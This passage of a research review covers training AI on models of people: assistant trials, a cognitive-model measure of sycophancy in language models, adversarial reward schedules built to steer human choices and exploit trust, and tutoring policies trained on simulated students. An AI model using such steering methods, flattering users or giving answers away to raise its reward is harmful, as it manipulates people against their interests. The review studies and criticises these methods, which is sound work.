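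Sixteen people then each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they worked alone, with each of the two AI assistants, and with an expert human helper, in random order. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the other AI assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several liked that after they removed one or two wrong blocks, it learned from the correction and removed others like them.

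Sixteen people is a small sample, and their helpfulness ratings can't be used to measure a transfer gap because the simulation has no equivalent. But the assistant that did better with the simulated person also did better with real people, even though its human model was based on only five builders. Those five had been given blueprints, so the researchers didn't have to infer their goals from behaviour.

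Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chat assistants in the same way. A language model would play a user with a hidden task, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed it. Building an accurate human model would be harder, because people rarely have a detailed plan for what they want from a conversation.

### Measuring how language models balance honesty and kindness

Theory of mind also applies to the choice of words. A listener infers what a speaker thinks, and the speaker anticipates this when deciding what to say. In 2020, Erica Yoon and colleagues used this idea to model polite speech. In a simplified version, the speaker gives each possible remark $u$ a utility of

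$$U(u) = \omega_{\text{inf}} \log P(s \mid u) + \omega_{\text{soc}}\,\mathbb{E}[V \mid u]$$

where $P(s \mid u)$ is the probability that the listener will infer the speaker's true opinion $s$, and $\mathbb{E}[V \mid u]$ is how good an opinion the listener will infer on average. The weights $\omega_{\text{inf}}$ and $\omega_{\text{soc}}$ set how much the speaker cares about being informative and being kind. The speaker then chooses by the same noisy rule as before.

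In an invented example, a friend's cake deserves one star out of five. If you call it "terrible", the friend has an 80% chance of inferring one star, and their average guess is 1.2 stars. If you call it "not amazing", the chance falls to 30% and the average guess rises to 2.3 stars. If you call it "good", the chance is 2% and the average guess is 4 stars.

| Weights (informative, kind) | "Terrible" | "Not amazing" | "Good" |
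|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.2 | **0.06** | −0.50 | −2.33 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.49 | **0.55** | 0.04 |
| 0.2, 0.8 | 0.92 | 1.60 | **2.42** |

A frank speaker prefers "terrible", a kind one prefers "good", and one who cares equally about honesty and kindness prefers "not amazing". Yoon and colleagues found that people trying to be both informative and kind did use more indirect phrases like this for bad work. The full model adds a third weight for how much the speaker wants to be seen as striking a particular balance between honesty and kindness.

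In *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used this model to evaluate AI systems, not to train them. They gave language models situations like the one with the cake, recorded which of eight remarks each chose, and estimated the weights that best explained the choices. Versions that reasoned before answering projected a greater concern for being informative than versions that didn't. Instructions to be informative or kind shifted the estimates in the expected directions, but by much more than similar instructions had shifted the estimates for people.

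When told to make someone feel good, the language models put little weight on being informative or kind and a lot on appearing kind. Murthy and colleagues interpret this as a sign of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. But the models had been told to please, so the result doesn't show that the measure would detect unprompted sycophancy. The researchers suggest testing the measure on models trained to be sycophantic.

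The researchers also tracked the weights while training two small open models, Qwen and Llama, on preference data. The weights changed most in the first quarter of training. The two models still differed whichever data set or training method the researchers used, so a developer who wants a franker assistant may need to start from a different base model.

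## Steering human choices with reward schedules optimised against learning models

Researchers can use a model of a person to train a manipulative system as easily as a helpful one. Several groups have used models of how people learn from rewards to design reward schedules that steer people towards one of two equally generous options, and then tested those schedules on real people. Simulated and real people both produce a list of left and right choices in this task, so researchers can directly measure the transfer gap, which is the difference between a schedule's effect on the model and its effect on people.

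### A hundred choices and fifty rewards

*From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) announced the task as an open competition. A person chooses between two options 100 times and after each choice learns only whether it produced a small reward. For each trial, the designer assigns a reward to one option, both or neither, and must assign exactly 25 rewards to each option overall. The designer tries to make people choose one option, the target, as often as possible. Dan and Loewenstein compare this to spreading a few excellent guest lecturers over a year so that students keep attending.

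The designer can bias people's choices despite the equal split because people see only the rewards on the option they choose. If the designer places all 25 of the other option's rewards while someone is picking the target 80% of the time, that person will find about five of them, whereas someone choosing at random would find about half.

A simple schedule puts the target option's rewards at the beginning and the other option's at the end, relying on first impressions. Dan and Loewenstein call this kind of design "choice architecture" and use "choice engineering" for searching for the best schedule with a mathematical model of the person. About $6 \times 10^{46}$ fixed schedules obey the rules, so the search needs a simulated person.

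### Q-learning as a model of people

The usual simulated person for such tasks is Q-learning. With only two options and nothing else to keep track of, it amounts to the slot-machine model, with the same update rule, $Q_{\text{new}} = Q + \alpha\,(r - Q)$, for the chosen option. The chance of choosing the target is

$$P(\text{target}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\,(Q_{\text{target}} - Q_{\text{other}})}}$$

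A person with $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\beta = 3$ who values the target at 0.5 and the other option at 0.3 chooses the target 65% of the time. If they choose it and get nothing, its value falls to $0.5 + 0.2\,(0 - 0.5) = 0.4$, and the chance of choosing it again falls to 57%. If they get a reward, its value rises to 0.6 and the chance to 71%. The other option's value stays at 0.3 in both cases, even if choosing it would have given a reward.

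Psychologists often fit reinforcement learning models to people's choices, with mixed success. In *Computational modelling reveals contrasting effects on reinforcement learning and cognitive flexibility*, a simple reinforcement learning model best described the choices of patients and healthy volunteers. In *Catecholamine precursor modulation of human exploration*, models of a Bayesian learner fit better than every version of Q-learning, and adding a habit of repeating earlier choices improved the fit further.

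Some human behaviour doesn't fit the Q-learning update rule. Plonsky and Erev (2017), in *Learning in settings with partial feedback and the wavy recency effect*, found that after a risky option produces a rare win, people are fairly likely to choose it again on the next trial and least likely on the one after that. That likelihood then rises for about 15 trials before falling. In Q-learning, a win raises the option's value immediately, and nothing in the equations produces a dip followed by a recovery.

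Dan and Loewenstein tested five reward schedules on a simulated Q-learner to show how much the choice of model matters. Some schedules were optimised for Q-learning and others for CATIE, a rival model in which people look for patterns. The table shows how often the Q-learner chose the target.

| Schedule | Fixed in advance | Adapting to each choice |
|---|---|---|
| Target's rewards first | 55% | – |
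| Optimised for Q-learning | 64% | 70% |
| Optimised for CATIE | 53% | 52% |

A designer with the wrong model did slightly worse than one with no model. Letting the schedule adapt gave the designer much more control over the simulated person when the model was right, but didn't help when it was wrong.

### An adversary trained on a copy of people

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) replaced the theory with a recurrent neural network that learned to model people. Such a network carries a summary of everything so far from one trial to the next and can learn many different ways of reacting to rewards. Dezfouli had argued in *Models that learn how humans learn* (2019) that the usual models make such specific assumptions that they may miss much of what people do.

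The method has three stages:

1. **Copying people.** The network learns to predict each person's next choice from their earlier choices and rewards. Dezfouli and colleagues used existing data from 484 people.
2. **Training the adversary.** The researchers freeze the network and train a second one, the adversary, by reinforcement learning. On each trial the adversary decides whether to put a reward on each option, and it earns a point whenever the simulated person chooses the target. It can read the simulated person's internal state, and it knows how many rewards it has used.
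3. **Facing real people.** The copy no longer chooses anything, but it keeps running. It takes in the real person's choices and rewards, and the adversary uses its internal state as a summary of that person's history.

The adversary got the simulated person to choose the target 76.4% of the time, and it got 157 new people, recruited online, to choose it 70% of the time. With this transfer gap of 6.4 percentage points, the adversary kept about three-quarters of its advantage over an even split.

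They suggest that the gap may partly reflect differences between the people they modelled and the people they tested. Distribution shift is another plausible cause, because the model learned from people whose rewards arrived at random but had to predict how people would react to rewards arranged to mislead them. *Model Calibration (prior to the competition)* reports that the data released by the competition's organisers came from 400 people who each faced one of 20 random schedules with 25 rewards on each side, and another 100 who faced a random schedule with 33 rewards on one side and 17 on the other. Dezfouli and colleagues kept the model small, with at most ten memory units, to limit errors from this kind of shift.

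How the researchers chose the adversary may have widened the gap a little. They tried 18 combinations of training settings, tested each at nine points in training, and kept the adversary that scored highest against the copy. Each of the 162 candidates played 2,000 simulated sessions, so luck probably added no more than a point to the winner's score. But choosing by that score also favours adversaries that exploit the copy's quirks, and running more simulated sessions can't correct that.

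A test on simulated learners suggests that the method itself works well. The researchers generated data from 1,000 simulated Q-learners, trained a network to copy them, and trained an adversary on the copy. The adversary scored 73.8% against the copy and 73.4% against Q-learning itself, even though its training did not use the fact that the original was a Q-learner. People are evidently harder to copy from the available data, or vary more from one sample to the next.

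If the first adversary falls short, a designer can add the data from testing it, refit the copy and train again. Dezfouli and colleagues conjecture that repeating this will often converge on the desired behaviour. They didn't try it, so their 70% result comes from a single attempt.

### How the adversary hides rewards

Against Q-learning, the adversary assigned a few rewards to the target and none to the other option during the first half, which was enough to keep the simulated person choosing the target 70% to 80% of the time. Towards the end, it used up the other option's rewards while the simulated person was still mostly choosing the target, and it assigned more rewards to the target to offset any that the simulated person found on the other option.

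The adversary for people used different tactics. In one simulated session, it began with consecutive rewards on the target. Once the simulated person was choosing the target consistently, it rewarded the target only occasionally, which saved rewards for later without weakening the preference much. Meanwhile, it assigned the other option's rewards to trials on which the simulated person was unlikely to choose that option. When the simulated person switched away from the target, it briefly rewarded the target more often to bring them back.

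Another simulated person tended to alternate. After trying the other option and getting nothing, they usually returned to the target on the next trial. The adversary then placed a reward on the option they had just left. As a result, the person rarely received a reward from the other option, although it held as many rewards as the target.

### Testing each adversary on the wrong learner

Dezfouli and colleagues also swapped the opponents, and researchers can run the same check on chat assistants by using two different simulated users. The table gives the share of choices that went to the target.

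| Adversary | Q-learning | Copy of Q-learning | Copy of people | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built for Q-learning | 73.4% | 73.8% | 58.1% | – |
| Built for people | – | 55.2% | 76.4% | 70% |

Each adversary lost most of its advantage when it faced the learner it wasn't built for. The one built for Q-learning had an advantage of 23.4 points over an even split against Q-learning, but only 8.1 points against the copy of people. The advantage of the one built for the copy of people fell from 26.4 points against that copy to 5.2 against Q-learning. Testing the Q-learning adversary only on Q-learning would not have revealed its drop.

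Both of the low figures come from simulations. The main text gives 55.2% as the result against a Q-learner, but the supplement by Dezfouli and colleagues shows that the opponent was the network copying Q-learning. The copy was so close to the original that this hardly matters. The 58.1% needs more caution because Dezfouli and colleagues didn't test the Q-learning adversary on people. The figure comes from their model of people, which overstated the other adversary's success with real people by 6.4 points and could overstate or understate this one's.

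### Provoking errors and building trust

The same method worked in two quite different tasks. In the go/no-go task, people see 350 shapes and press the space bar for the common kind but not for the rare kind, which makes up a tenth of the shapes. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes and received no information about the person's responses. It was trained against a model fitted to the responses of 770 people who had seen the shapes in random order.

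The adversary spread the rare shapes over the whole session but put more of them towards the end, when people were more prone to slip. Bunching them all at the end would probably have failed, because people would have had to stay alert for only a short time. The 139 people who faced the adversary's order made 11.7 errors on average, 23% more than the 9.5 for a random order, though participants were unlikely to notice the change. The analysis left out people with 32 or more errors in both conditions, so it doesn't cover the least attentive.

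The other task is a ten-round trust game. In each round, a person receives 20 units of money and can invest any part of it with a trustee, played by the adversary. The investment triples, and the trustee returns 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the tripled sum. The researchers trained a model to imitate 232 people who had played against random repayments. They then used this model to train one adversary to earn as much as possible and another to make both players' total earnings equal.

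The selfish adversary repaid generously at first, cut its repayments sharply once people trusted it, and returned nothing in the last round. With 209 people, it earned significantly more than random repayments or the fair adversary did. The fair adversary, tested on 155 people, left a significantly smaller gap between the players' earnings than random repayments did. Both adversaries did slightly worse with people than in simulation.

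The fair adversary also began with high repayments, to encourage larger investments that it could later divide evenly. If someone invests only 4 units, they keep 16 and the trustee receives 12, and no repayment can close that gap. If they invest 10, they keep 10 and the trustee receives 30, so returning 10 leaves each with 20.

### The competition: CATIE and RaCaS

Dan and Loewenstein's Choice Engineering Competition had separate tracks for static schedules, which fix every reward in advance, and dynamic ones, which respond to the subject's choices. Each entrant could be first author of one entry per track. The 3,521 subjects each faced a single schedule. The organisers assigned more subjects to schedules that did well early on, so that chance would be less likely to decide the winner.

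Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein (2025), in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models*, concluded that choice engineering was the most successful way to shape behaviour in the task. The winning static schedule came from CATIE, the model that Plonsky had developed with Ido Erev. As Hebrew University's *Beyond intuition* (2025) explains, the name stands for four tendencies that the model combines:

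- **Contingent average:** People recall earlier occasions when the latest outcomes were the same as now, and choose what paid best on those occasions.
- **Trend:** They react to whether payoffs seem to be rising or falling.
- **Inertia:** They often just repeat their last choice.
- **Exploration:** They sometimes try something else, especially after a surprise.

Suppose an option has paid 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0. Its plain average is 0.43. But a 1 followed each earlier 0, so the contingent average for the next choice is 1, and a person who notices the pattern will confidently choose that option again. Q-learning doesn't use the pattern. It values the option as one that pays a bit less than half the time, and the last 0 has just lowered its estimate.

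CATIE's richer account of behaviour probably explains its win. A static schedule can't adapt to unexpected behaviour, so its designer has to predict the whole session, including when people will repeat a choice out of habit and when a surprise will make them switch. Before the competition, Plonsky and Erev had already found that CATIE described the data from a 2010 prediction tournament better than the leading models. According to Hebrew University, CATIE's schedule significantly outperformed those based on Q-learning, so the results with real people confirm the weakness in Q-learning that the simulated cross-test suggested.

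*Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes the competition's outcome very differently. It reports that the team's own entry, RaCaS ("Regularity as Carrot and Stick"), beat every other algorithm, with people choosing the target 69.8% of the time. The team designed RaCaS from intuition.

When a person keeps choosing the target, RaCaS rewards them in a simple rhythm. At first it rewards every second click, then every third, fourth and fifth, and towards the end the rewards come closer together again. People can discover one pattern and then work out a slightly different one. If they try the other option, the pattern stops until they commit to the target again. RaCaS hides most of the other option's rewards by placing them on the same trials as the target's, when a committed person is about to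 collect a reward anyway. It places the rest in the final trials.

The two accounts are compatible because they concern different tracks. CATIE produced the best static schedule, and RaCaS was the best dynamic one. A dynamic schedule has an advantage however it was designed, since it can do anything a static schedule can and also react to the person. RaCaS's higher score therefore doesn't show that intuition works better than models.

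Comparing four results from people is more informative. The score for CATIE's schedule follows from the differences that Shani-Narkiss and colleagues report between RaCaS and the static winner. The score for the RaCaS team's own static schedule comes from their account, *Behind RaCaS*, on Springer Nature Communities.

| | Static | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|
| Designed with a model | about 65% (CATIE) | 70% (Dezfouli and colleagues) |
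| Designed from intuition | about 64% | 69.8% (RaCaS) |

Adapting to the person added about 5 points. The best intuitive designs and the model-based ones scored almost the same in both columns, and the RaCaS team report that their static schedule wasn't significantly worse than the winner. The adversary by Dezfouli and colleagues wasn't a competition entry, but it was tested on people doing the same task, recruited through the same online service and paid at the same rates.

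The intuitive figures come from one unusually good team, so they don't show what an average designer would achieve. The team also had feedback from people. They tried their static schedules on themselves and on colleagues, who kept saying they had figured out the logic, and this gave the team the idea for RaCaS. They then refined the algorithm with more informal tests. Dezfouli and colleagues reached the same score without showing an adversary to anyone before the final experiment. They used only choices that others had already collected, and their model took the place of repeated informal tests on people.

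Shani-Narkiss and colleagues argue that RaCaS's success is hard to explain with models based only on learning from rewards, because people seemed to value the regularity itself. They acknowledge that a feeling of control or a dislike of uncertainty could also explain the result. But CATIE also assumes that people search for patterns, so the winners of the two tracks have more in common than the dispute between models and intuition suggests.

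Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein also propose such contests as a new way to compare theories, in which the best model is the one whose schedules steer people most effectively. This is a harder test than predicting choices under ordinary schedules, because a designer's search tends to find schedules where the model is wrong. But a schedule's score also depends on how thoroughly its designer searched, so a good model could lose to a worse one whose designer searched more thoroughly.

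### Predicting choices and serving people

A model that predicts what people will choose contains no information about what is good for them. The adversary earned points when people chose the target, whether or not that choice earned them a reward. The harm is easy to measure in the two-option task, where people were trying to collect rewards worth one cent each. Under RaCaS they collected about 25 on average, no more than they would have by choosing at random. Those who chose the target 40% to 60% of the time collected 28, compared with 24.6 for everyone else. People who stuck to the pattern missed many of the rewards that RaCaS placed at the end.

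The loss is only a few cents, but a more accurate model would make it larger. Judging by the cross-test, moving from a poor model of people to a good one raises the target's share from 58% to 76% in simulation. A small transfer gap benefits the user of a tutor or an assistant, but it also means that an adversary's manipulation works on real people almost as well as on simulated ones. The bargaining agent that made lower offers to cheerful responders raises a milder version of the same concern.

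Better prediction doesn't help to identify mistakes, either, because the network copies a person's errors along with their sensible choices without distinguishing between them. Someone who looked only at the choices might conclude that people liked the target, when the reward schedule had produced the preference. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof implies that a designer who wants to help needs evidence beyond behaviour, such as people's stated goals or how they fare afterwards.

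Dezfouli and colleagues reply that "exactly the same framework can be used for cooperative ends", and they demonstrate this with the fair trustee. They are right about the method, since the selfish and fair adversaries trained against the same model of the same people and differed only in their reward. In the two-option task, a designer could likewise reward the adversary for every cent the person collects, and it would learn to put rewards on the option the person was about to choose.

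But the fair trustee also shows that a well-meant objective can easily miss what matters to people. Its score depended only on the difference between the players' earnings. If the person invests 5 units in a round and gets nothing back, both players end up with 15. If the person invests all 20 and gets half of the tripled sum back, both end up with 30. Both outcomes get the same score, although each player earns twice as much in the second. People did invest more as the trustee kept repaying them, but only because larger investments were easier to divide evenly.

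Whoever sets the objective decides who benefits from the accuracy. A company that schedules rewards in an app may care about how much time or money users spend, which is far easier to measure than whether they are better off. In its statement, Hebrew University suggests uses in education and public health and reports the researchers' view that ethical frameworks will be essential. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues, who are more worried about misuse, warn regulators that subtle changes to how choices are presented can do real harm, and that some companies may benefit from the belief that such changes don't work.

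That belief has some basis outside the laboratory. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of nudges, small changes meant to steer people towards better decisions, which found an average effect of only 0.04 standard deviations after correcting for unpublished failures, compared with 1.16 for RaCaS. But in the laboratory task the designer controls every reward, and people can't look anything up, ask a friend or do something else, so the effect would probably shrink a lot in ordinary life. An app that controls most of the feedback its users receive is closer to the laboratory task, and its owner may have records of millions of people instead of 484.

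The models might also help expose steering. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues fitted networks with only four memory units to people's choices under adversarial reward schedules, then examined the preference each person would settle into after a long run without rewards. For one option, this resting preference moved from −0.24 to 1.11. If these numbers are log-odds, an unrewarded person went from choosing that option 44% of the time to 75%. About 36% of people resisted the steering, mostly those who were nearly indifferent between the options beforehand.

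George and colleagues propose an audit based on this measure. An auditor would fit a small network to each user's records and flag anyone whose resting preference had drifted outside the normal range. The auditor would first need records from people whom nobody had tried to steer, which may be hard to find for a popular app. The audit also can't distinguish harmful steering from helpful steering, so it could flag people whom a schedule had steered into a habit they had asked for help with.

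## Tutoring policies trained against models of student learning

A teacher, like the designer of a reward schedule, chooses what someone sees next to change what they do later. Researchers have used models of learning to optimise these choices since at least 1962, when Richard Smallwood designed a policy for a computerised teaching machine and tried it on students. Of all the uses of psychological models in training, this one has the longest record of tests on people.

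A tutoring policy chooses the student's next activity, such as a problem, a flashcard or a worked example. To plan more than one step ahead, it needs a model of how each activity changes what the student knows. A program can't observe that knowledge directly and has to estimate it from the student's answers.

### Estimating what a student knows

In Bayesian knowledge tracing, which Albert Corbett and John Anderson developed in the 1990s, a student either has a skill or doesn't. The program keeps an estimate $m$ of the probability that they have it. A student with the skill still answers wrongly with probability $s$ (a slip), and a student without it answers correctly with probability $g$ (a guess). After a correct answer, Bayes' rule gives

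$$m_{\text{new}} = \frac{m(1-s)}{m(1-s) + (1-m)\,g}$$

The exercise may also teach the skill to a student who lacked it. If the chance of that is $l$, the estimate then rises by $l$ times the remaining probability that the student lacks the skill.

Suppose the mastery estimate $m$ is 0.40, the slip rate is 0.10, the guess rate is 0.20 and the learning rate is 0.15. After a correct answer, the estimate becomes $0.36/(0.36+0.12)$, or 0.75. The learning step then adds $0.15 \times 0.25$, raising it to 0.79. A wrong answer would have lowered the estimate to 0.08, and the learning step would have raised it to 0.22. A second correct answer and learning step raise the estimate from 0.79 to just over 0.95, a common threshold for moving on to the next skill.

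### Predicting what a student will forget

Basic knowledge tracing doesn't include forgetting, which matters a great deal for vocabulary. A simple forgetting curve gives each word a half-life $h$, and the chance of recalling the word at time $t$ after the last review is

$$P(\text{recall}) = 2^{-t/h}$$

With a half-life of two days, recall is 71% after one day, 50% after two and 25% after four. A successful review lengthens the half-life. Reviews also help more when they are spread out, as Hermann Ebbinghaus found in 1885, so the policy shouldn't repeat a word the student has just seen. But if it waits too long, the student will probably have forgotten the word.

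An invented rule shows the trade-off. Suppose the chance of recall just before a review is $p$, and a successful review multiplies the half-life by $3-2p$ while a failed one leaves it unchanged. At 90% recall, a successful review lengthens the half-life by only a fifth, so the average gain is 18%. At 50% recall, half the reviews succeed and each success doubles the half-life, so the average gain is 50%. At 10% recall, the average gain is 18% again. Many policies work roughly this way, picking the item whose predicted recall is closest to a chosen threshold.

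### Training on a simulated student

Kubotani, Fukuhara and Morishima (2021), in *RLTutor*, combined a forgetting model with reinforcement learning. They first fitted the model to EdNet, a huge set of records from an app that prepares people for an English test. Their system then repeats three steps:

1. It adjusts the student model to fit the current student's answers so far.
2. It trains the policy on a simulated student. The policy picks an item, and the program draws a right or wrong answer with the probability the model predicts, then updates the simulated student's memory.
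3. It uses the trained policy to pick items for the real student.

The reward is the average logarithm of recall over all items. Raising recall of one word from 10% to 20% therefore adds as much reward as raising another from 40% to 80%, which discourages the policy from neglecting hard words.

The test covered 30 items over 15 simulated days, with another model of the same kind in place of a real student. The policy kept recall somewhat higher than the alternatives, though its performance declined in later sessions. Oddly, the Leitner system, a long-established flashcard schedule, did no better than random order. Kubotani and colleagues suggest that differences between the model and real students may have affected the results.

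### One learning curve, two lesson plans

Two models can fit the same records about equally well and still lead to different lessons. For example, psychologists in the 1960s had two simple models of vocabulary learning. In the all-or-none model, a student either knows a word or is guessing, and each presentation gives them some chance of learning it. In the incremental model, each presentation reduces the chance of an error by a fixed proportion.

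If guesses succeed 20% of the time and each presentation has a 50% chance of teaching the word, the all-or-none model predicts average error rates of 80%, 40% and 20% on the first three presentations. An incremental model that starts at 80% and halves the error rate after each presentation predicts the same curve.

Suppose a student misses words A and B on the first presentation, then gets A right and B wrong on the second. Under the all-or-none model, the student hadn't learned B before the second presentation, so the chance of another error is 40% for B and only 7% for A, and the policy should present B next. Under the incremental model, the chance of an error depends only on the number of presentations, so it is 20% for both words. The best policy is then to cycle through all the words, whatever the student answers. Researchers could distinguish the two models using records of individual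 answers, but not using average learning curves.

With newer models too, the effect of a reward can depend on which simulated student the policy is trained on. In *RL Reward Design in Personal Finance*, Argento and Wu trained tutoring policies on several simulated students and compared a reward based on quiz scores with one based on learned preferences. With a knowledge-tracing student, the preference reward made the policy teach a wider range of concepts. With deep knowledge tracing, in which a neural network predicts the student's answers, the same reward narrowed the range. The effect wasn't significant when they pooled the simulators.

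### What experiments with students found

*Where's The Reward?*, a 2019 review by Doroudi, Vincent Aleven and Emma Brunskill, covers 41 controlled studies, from 34 papers, that compared a learned policy with another way of ordering lessons. In each study, the policy or the student model behind it was learned from student data. The review excluded at least 23 papers that used only simulated data and 19 that learned a policy from students' records but never tried it on students.

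In 21 studies, at least one learned policy did significantly better than every baseline. The review gives this as 21 of 36, and *Real-World Testing Matters in Reinforcement Learning for Education* (Riedmann, D'Eramo and Lugrin, 2025) repeats the figure. But the outcomes listed in the review add up to 40 studies, so the true share is probably closer to half. Most of the studies fitted a model to students' records and optimised a policy against it, but some learned a policy from the data without modelling the student, so this share isn't a success rate for simulated students.

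Success depended heavily on what the policy had to choose:

- **Independent items:** In tasks such as learning vocabulary from flashcards, learned policies beat the baselines in 11 of 14 studies.
- **Types of activity:** When the choice was between, say, a worked example and a problem to solve, 4 of 10 studies found a clear advantage. Another 4 found one only for weaker students.
- **Connected topics:** When each topic built on others, as in school mathematics, no study found a policy that beat all its baselines.

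The review attributes much of this pattern to psychological theory. Memory researchers have good models of how people learn and forget separate facts, and policies improved as those models did. In two of the flashcard studies without a significant difference, the policy came from the all-or-none model, which ignores forgetting. In the only study where a baseline beat the learned policy, the baseline was also an adaptive policy. It came from a more sophisticated memory model than the learned policy did, although only the learned policy's model had parameters that had been fitted to data.

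However, the flashcard studies also differed from the others in having independent items and students who were mostly new to the material, which left more room for improvement. In classrooms, where students also learn from other sources, only 3 of 15 studies found a clear advantage for the learned policy. The review can't separate these explanations, though the comparisons between memory models are fairly good evidence that theory helps with flashcards.

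Weak baselines also made it easier for policies to succeed. Of the 24 studies that found an advantage for all students or for weaker ones, 17 compared the policy only with random order or with other learned policies that hadn't been shown to work. Only 6 of the 17 studies that found no such advantage used baselines this weak. In Richard Atkinson's 1972 experiment on German vocabulary, the learned policy did 108% better than random order. Students who chose their own words did 53% better than random order, so the policy's advantage over them was only about 36%.

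### A fractions tutor that didn't deliver

Two of Doroudi's own experiments with an online fractions tutor for fourth and fifth graders prompted the review. The researchers fitted a model called G-SCOPE to records from more than 1,000 students who had worked through the activities in partly random order. They derived an adaptive policy from the model and used the same model to predict scores on the 16-point final test. The baseline was a fixed curriculum that returned to each topic in turn.

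The table shows the predictions, the results with real students, and the predictions of two other models.

| | Baseline | Adaptive policy | Policy's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-SCOPE | 5.9 | 9.1 | 3.2 |
| Bayesian knowledge tracing | 6.5 | 7.0 | 0.5 |
| Deep knowledge tracing | 9.9 | 8.6 | −1.3 |
| Real students | 5.5 | 4.9 | −0.6 |

The difference between the real groups wasn't significant, but nothing close to the predicted lead of 3.2 points appeared. The transfer gap was 4.2 points for the adaptive policy and only 0.4 for the baseline. G-SCOPE would have seemed very accurate if it had been checked against the baseline alone. The error was in its predictions for the policy that the researchers had optimised against it, as would be expected from model exploitation.

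Deep knowledge tracing overestimated both scores by about 4 points but ranked the two policies in the same order as the students' average scores.

### Scoring a policy under several student models

In *Robust Evaluation Matrix* (2017), Doroudi, Aleven and Brunskill proposed making such comparisons before an experiment. Their matrix has a row for each student model and a column for each policy, and each cell contains the policy's predicted score with that model. Researchers keep a policy only if it does well in every row. In the fractions case, the matrix would have shown the risk, since the policy's lead nearly disappeared under one model and reversed under another. This is the same kind of check as swapping opponents in the two-option task.

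Importance sampling estimates a policy's value from old records, without a student model, by giving extra weight to students who happened to receive the lessons the policy would have chosen. But few students match a long sequence by chance, so simulated students are hard to avoid in long courses. If earlier students got a worked example or a problem at random at each of 20 steps, only about one in a million would match any particular sequence. Doroudi points out that for 50 steps, researchers would need more than $2^{50}$ students.

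The researchers used the matrix to choose a policy for their second fractions experiment. The new policy gave the quickest problems first, judging by average times in earlier data, and skipped any problem whose skills the student had probably mastered. The student models predicted that it would beat the baseline by 0.31 to 2.23 points, and most predicted a lead of at least one point. With 220 students, the average final score was 7.97 for the new policy and 8.12 for the baseline. From the first test to the last, students improved by 1.55 points with the new policy and 1.32 with the baseline. Neither difference was significant.

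The researchers found two likely reasons. The new students differed from those in the old data, and problems that had been quick now took much longer. Earlier students had typically reached those problems after plenty of practice, but the policy moved the problems to the beginning. Every model in the matrix drew its problem times from the old records, so they all made the same mistake. Agreement between models is good evidence only when their assumptions differ on the points that matter.

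### Tests since the review

Trials with learners still seem far from routine. In a more recent count, Riedmann and colleagues found that 37 of 80 publications on reinforcement learning in education relied on existing data or simulation. They also ran a five-week trial of a reading app with 56 primary school pupils. When a child made a mistake, the policy chose between encouragement, a hint and the solution. They pretrained the policy on data from the app, not on a simulated child, and it kept learning during the trial, much like the warm start proposed for exercise notifications. For the comparison group, the app followed rules written by experts. Reading improved in both groups, with no significant difference between them, and motivation fell in both.

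A simple simulated student can be good enough to train a useful policy. In the most encouraging recent case, Jonathan Bassen and colleagues trained a lesson scheduler on a learner simulated with Bayesian knowledge tracing, setting the learner's parameters from knowledge of the subject instead of fitting them to records (Zainal Azhar, Segal and Gal, *Optimizing Representations and Policies for Question Sequencing using Reinforcement Learning*). Riedmann and colleagues report that students in a linear algebra course gained significantly more with the learned scheduler than with an expert-designed one.

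Zainal Azhar and colleagues tested their question-ordering policies only offline, using EdNet. When they altered the simulated learners, the policies performed worse, especially with weaker learners. This is worrying for a tutor because weaker students have the most to gain from good teaching.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning of Marked Temporal Point Processes*, Upadhyay, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2018) used data from the language app Duolingo to train a policy that decides when to show each item, but tested it only in simulation. In *A Pre-Trained Graph-Based Model for Adaptive Sequencing of Educational Documents*, Vassoyan, Schütt and colleagues (2024) pretrained a recommender on simulated students taking 14 real online courses, then moved it to new material. The simulated students learned everything in a document if they had the prerequisites, and nothing otherwise. Pretraining greatly reduced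 the number of interactions the recommender needed on the new material, but those interactions were also with simulated students.

Student models can also help people design lessons without training a policy. *Evaluating Alternative Training Interventions Using Personalized Computational Models of Learning* (MacLellan, Stowers and Brady, 2023) tuned models to individual learners so that designers could compare versions of a fractions tutor without running a costly experiment for each one.

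### Language models as simulated students

Knowledge tracing predicts whether a student's answer will be right, but it can't hold a conversation, so researchers now use language models as simulated students to train conversational tutors. *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) explains that general-purpose assistants often reveal the solution too early, and one aim of this training is to correct that.

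Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a tutor with 7 billion parameters on conversations with a simulated student, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The two discussed mathematics problems that the student model could solve on its own between 1% and 60% of the time. After each conversation, the student model tried the problem several times. The reward was

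$$r = r_{\text{sol}} + \lambda\,(r_{\text{ped}} - 1)$$

where $r_{\text{sol}}$ is the share of correct attempts. The term $r_{\text{ped}}$ is 1 if AI judges accept the tutor's teaching and 0 if any of them objects, for example because the tutor gave the answer away. An objection therefore costs $\lambda$. If revealing the answer leads to 80% correct attempts and giving hints leads to 50%, the tutor does better by revealing the answer when $\lambda$ is 0. When $\lambda$ is 0.5, revealing the answer earns only 0.3 and hints earn 0.5.

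The table gives the results on 500 new problems. The middle column shows how many percentage points the student model's success rate rose after the conversation.

| Tutor | Rise in success rate | Conversations that gave away the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| Trained, $\lambda = 0$ | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| Trained, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| Trained, $\lambda = 0.75$ | 25.3 | 10.6% |
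| Trained, $\lambda = 1.5$ | 21.2 | 5.4% |
| LearnLM 2.0 Flash | 4.3 | 0.9% |

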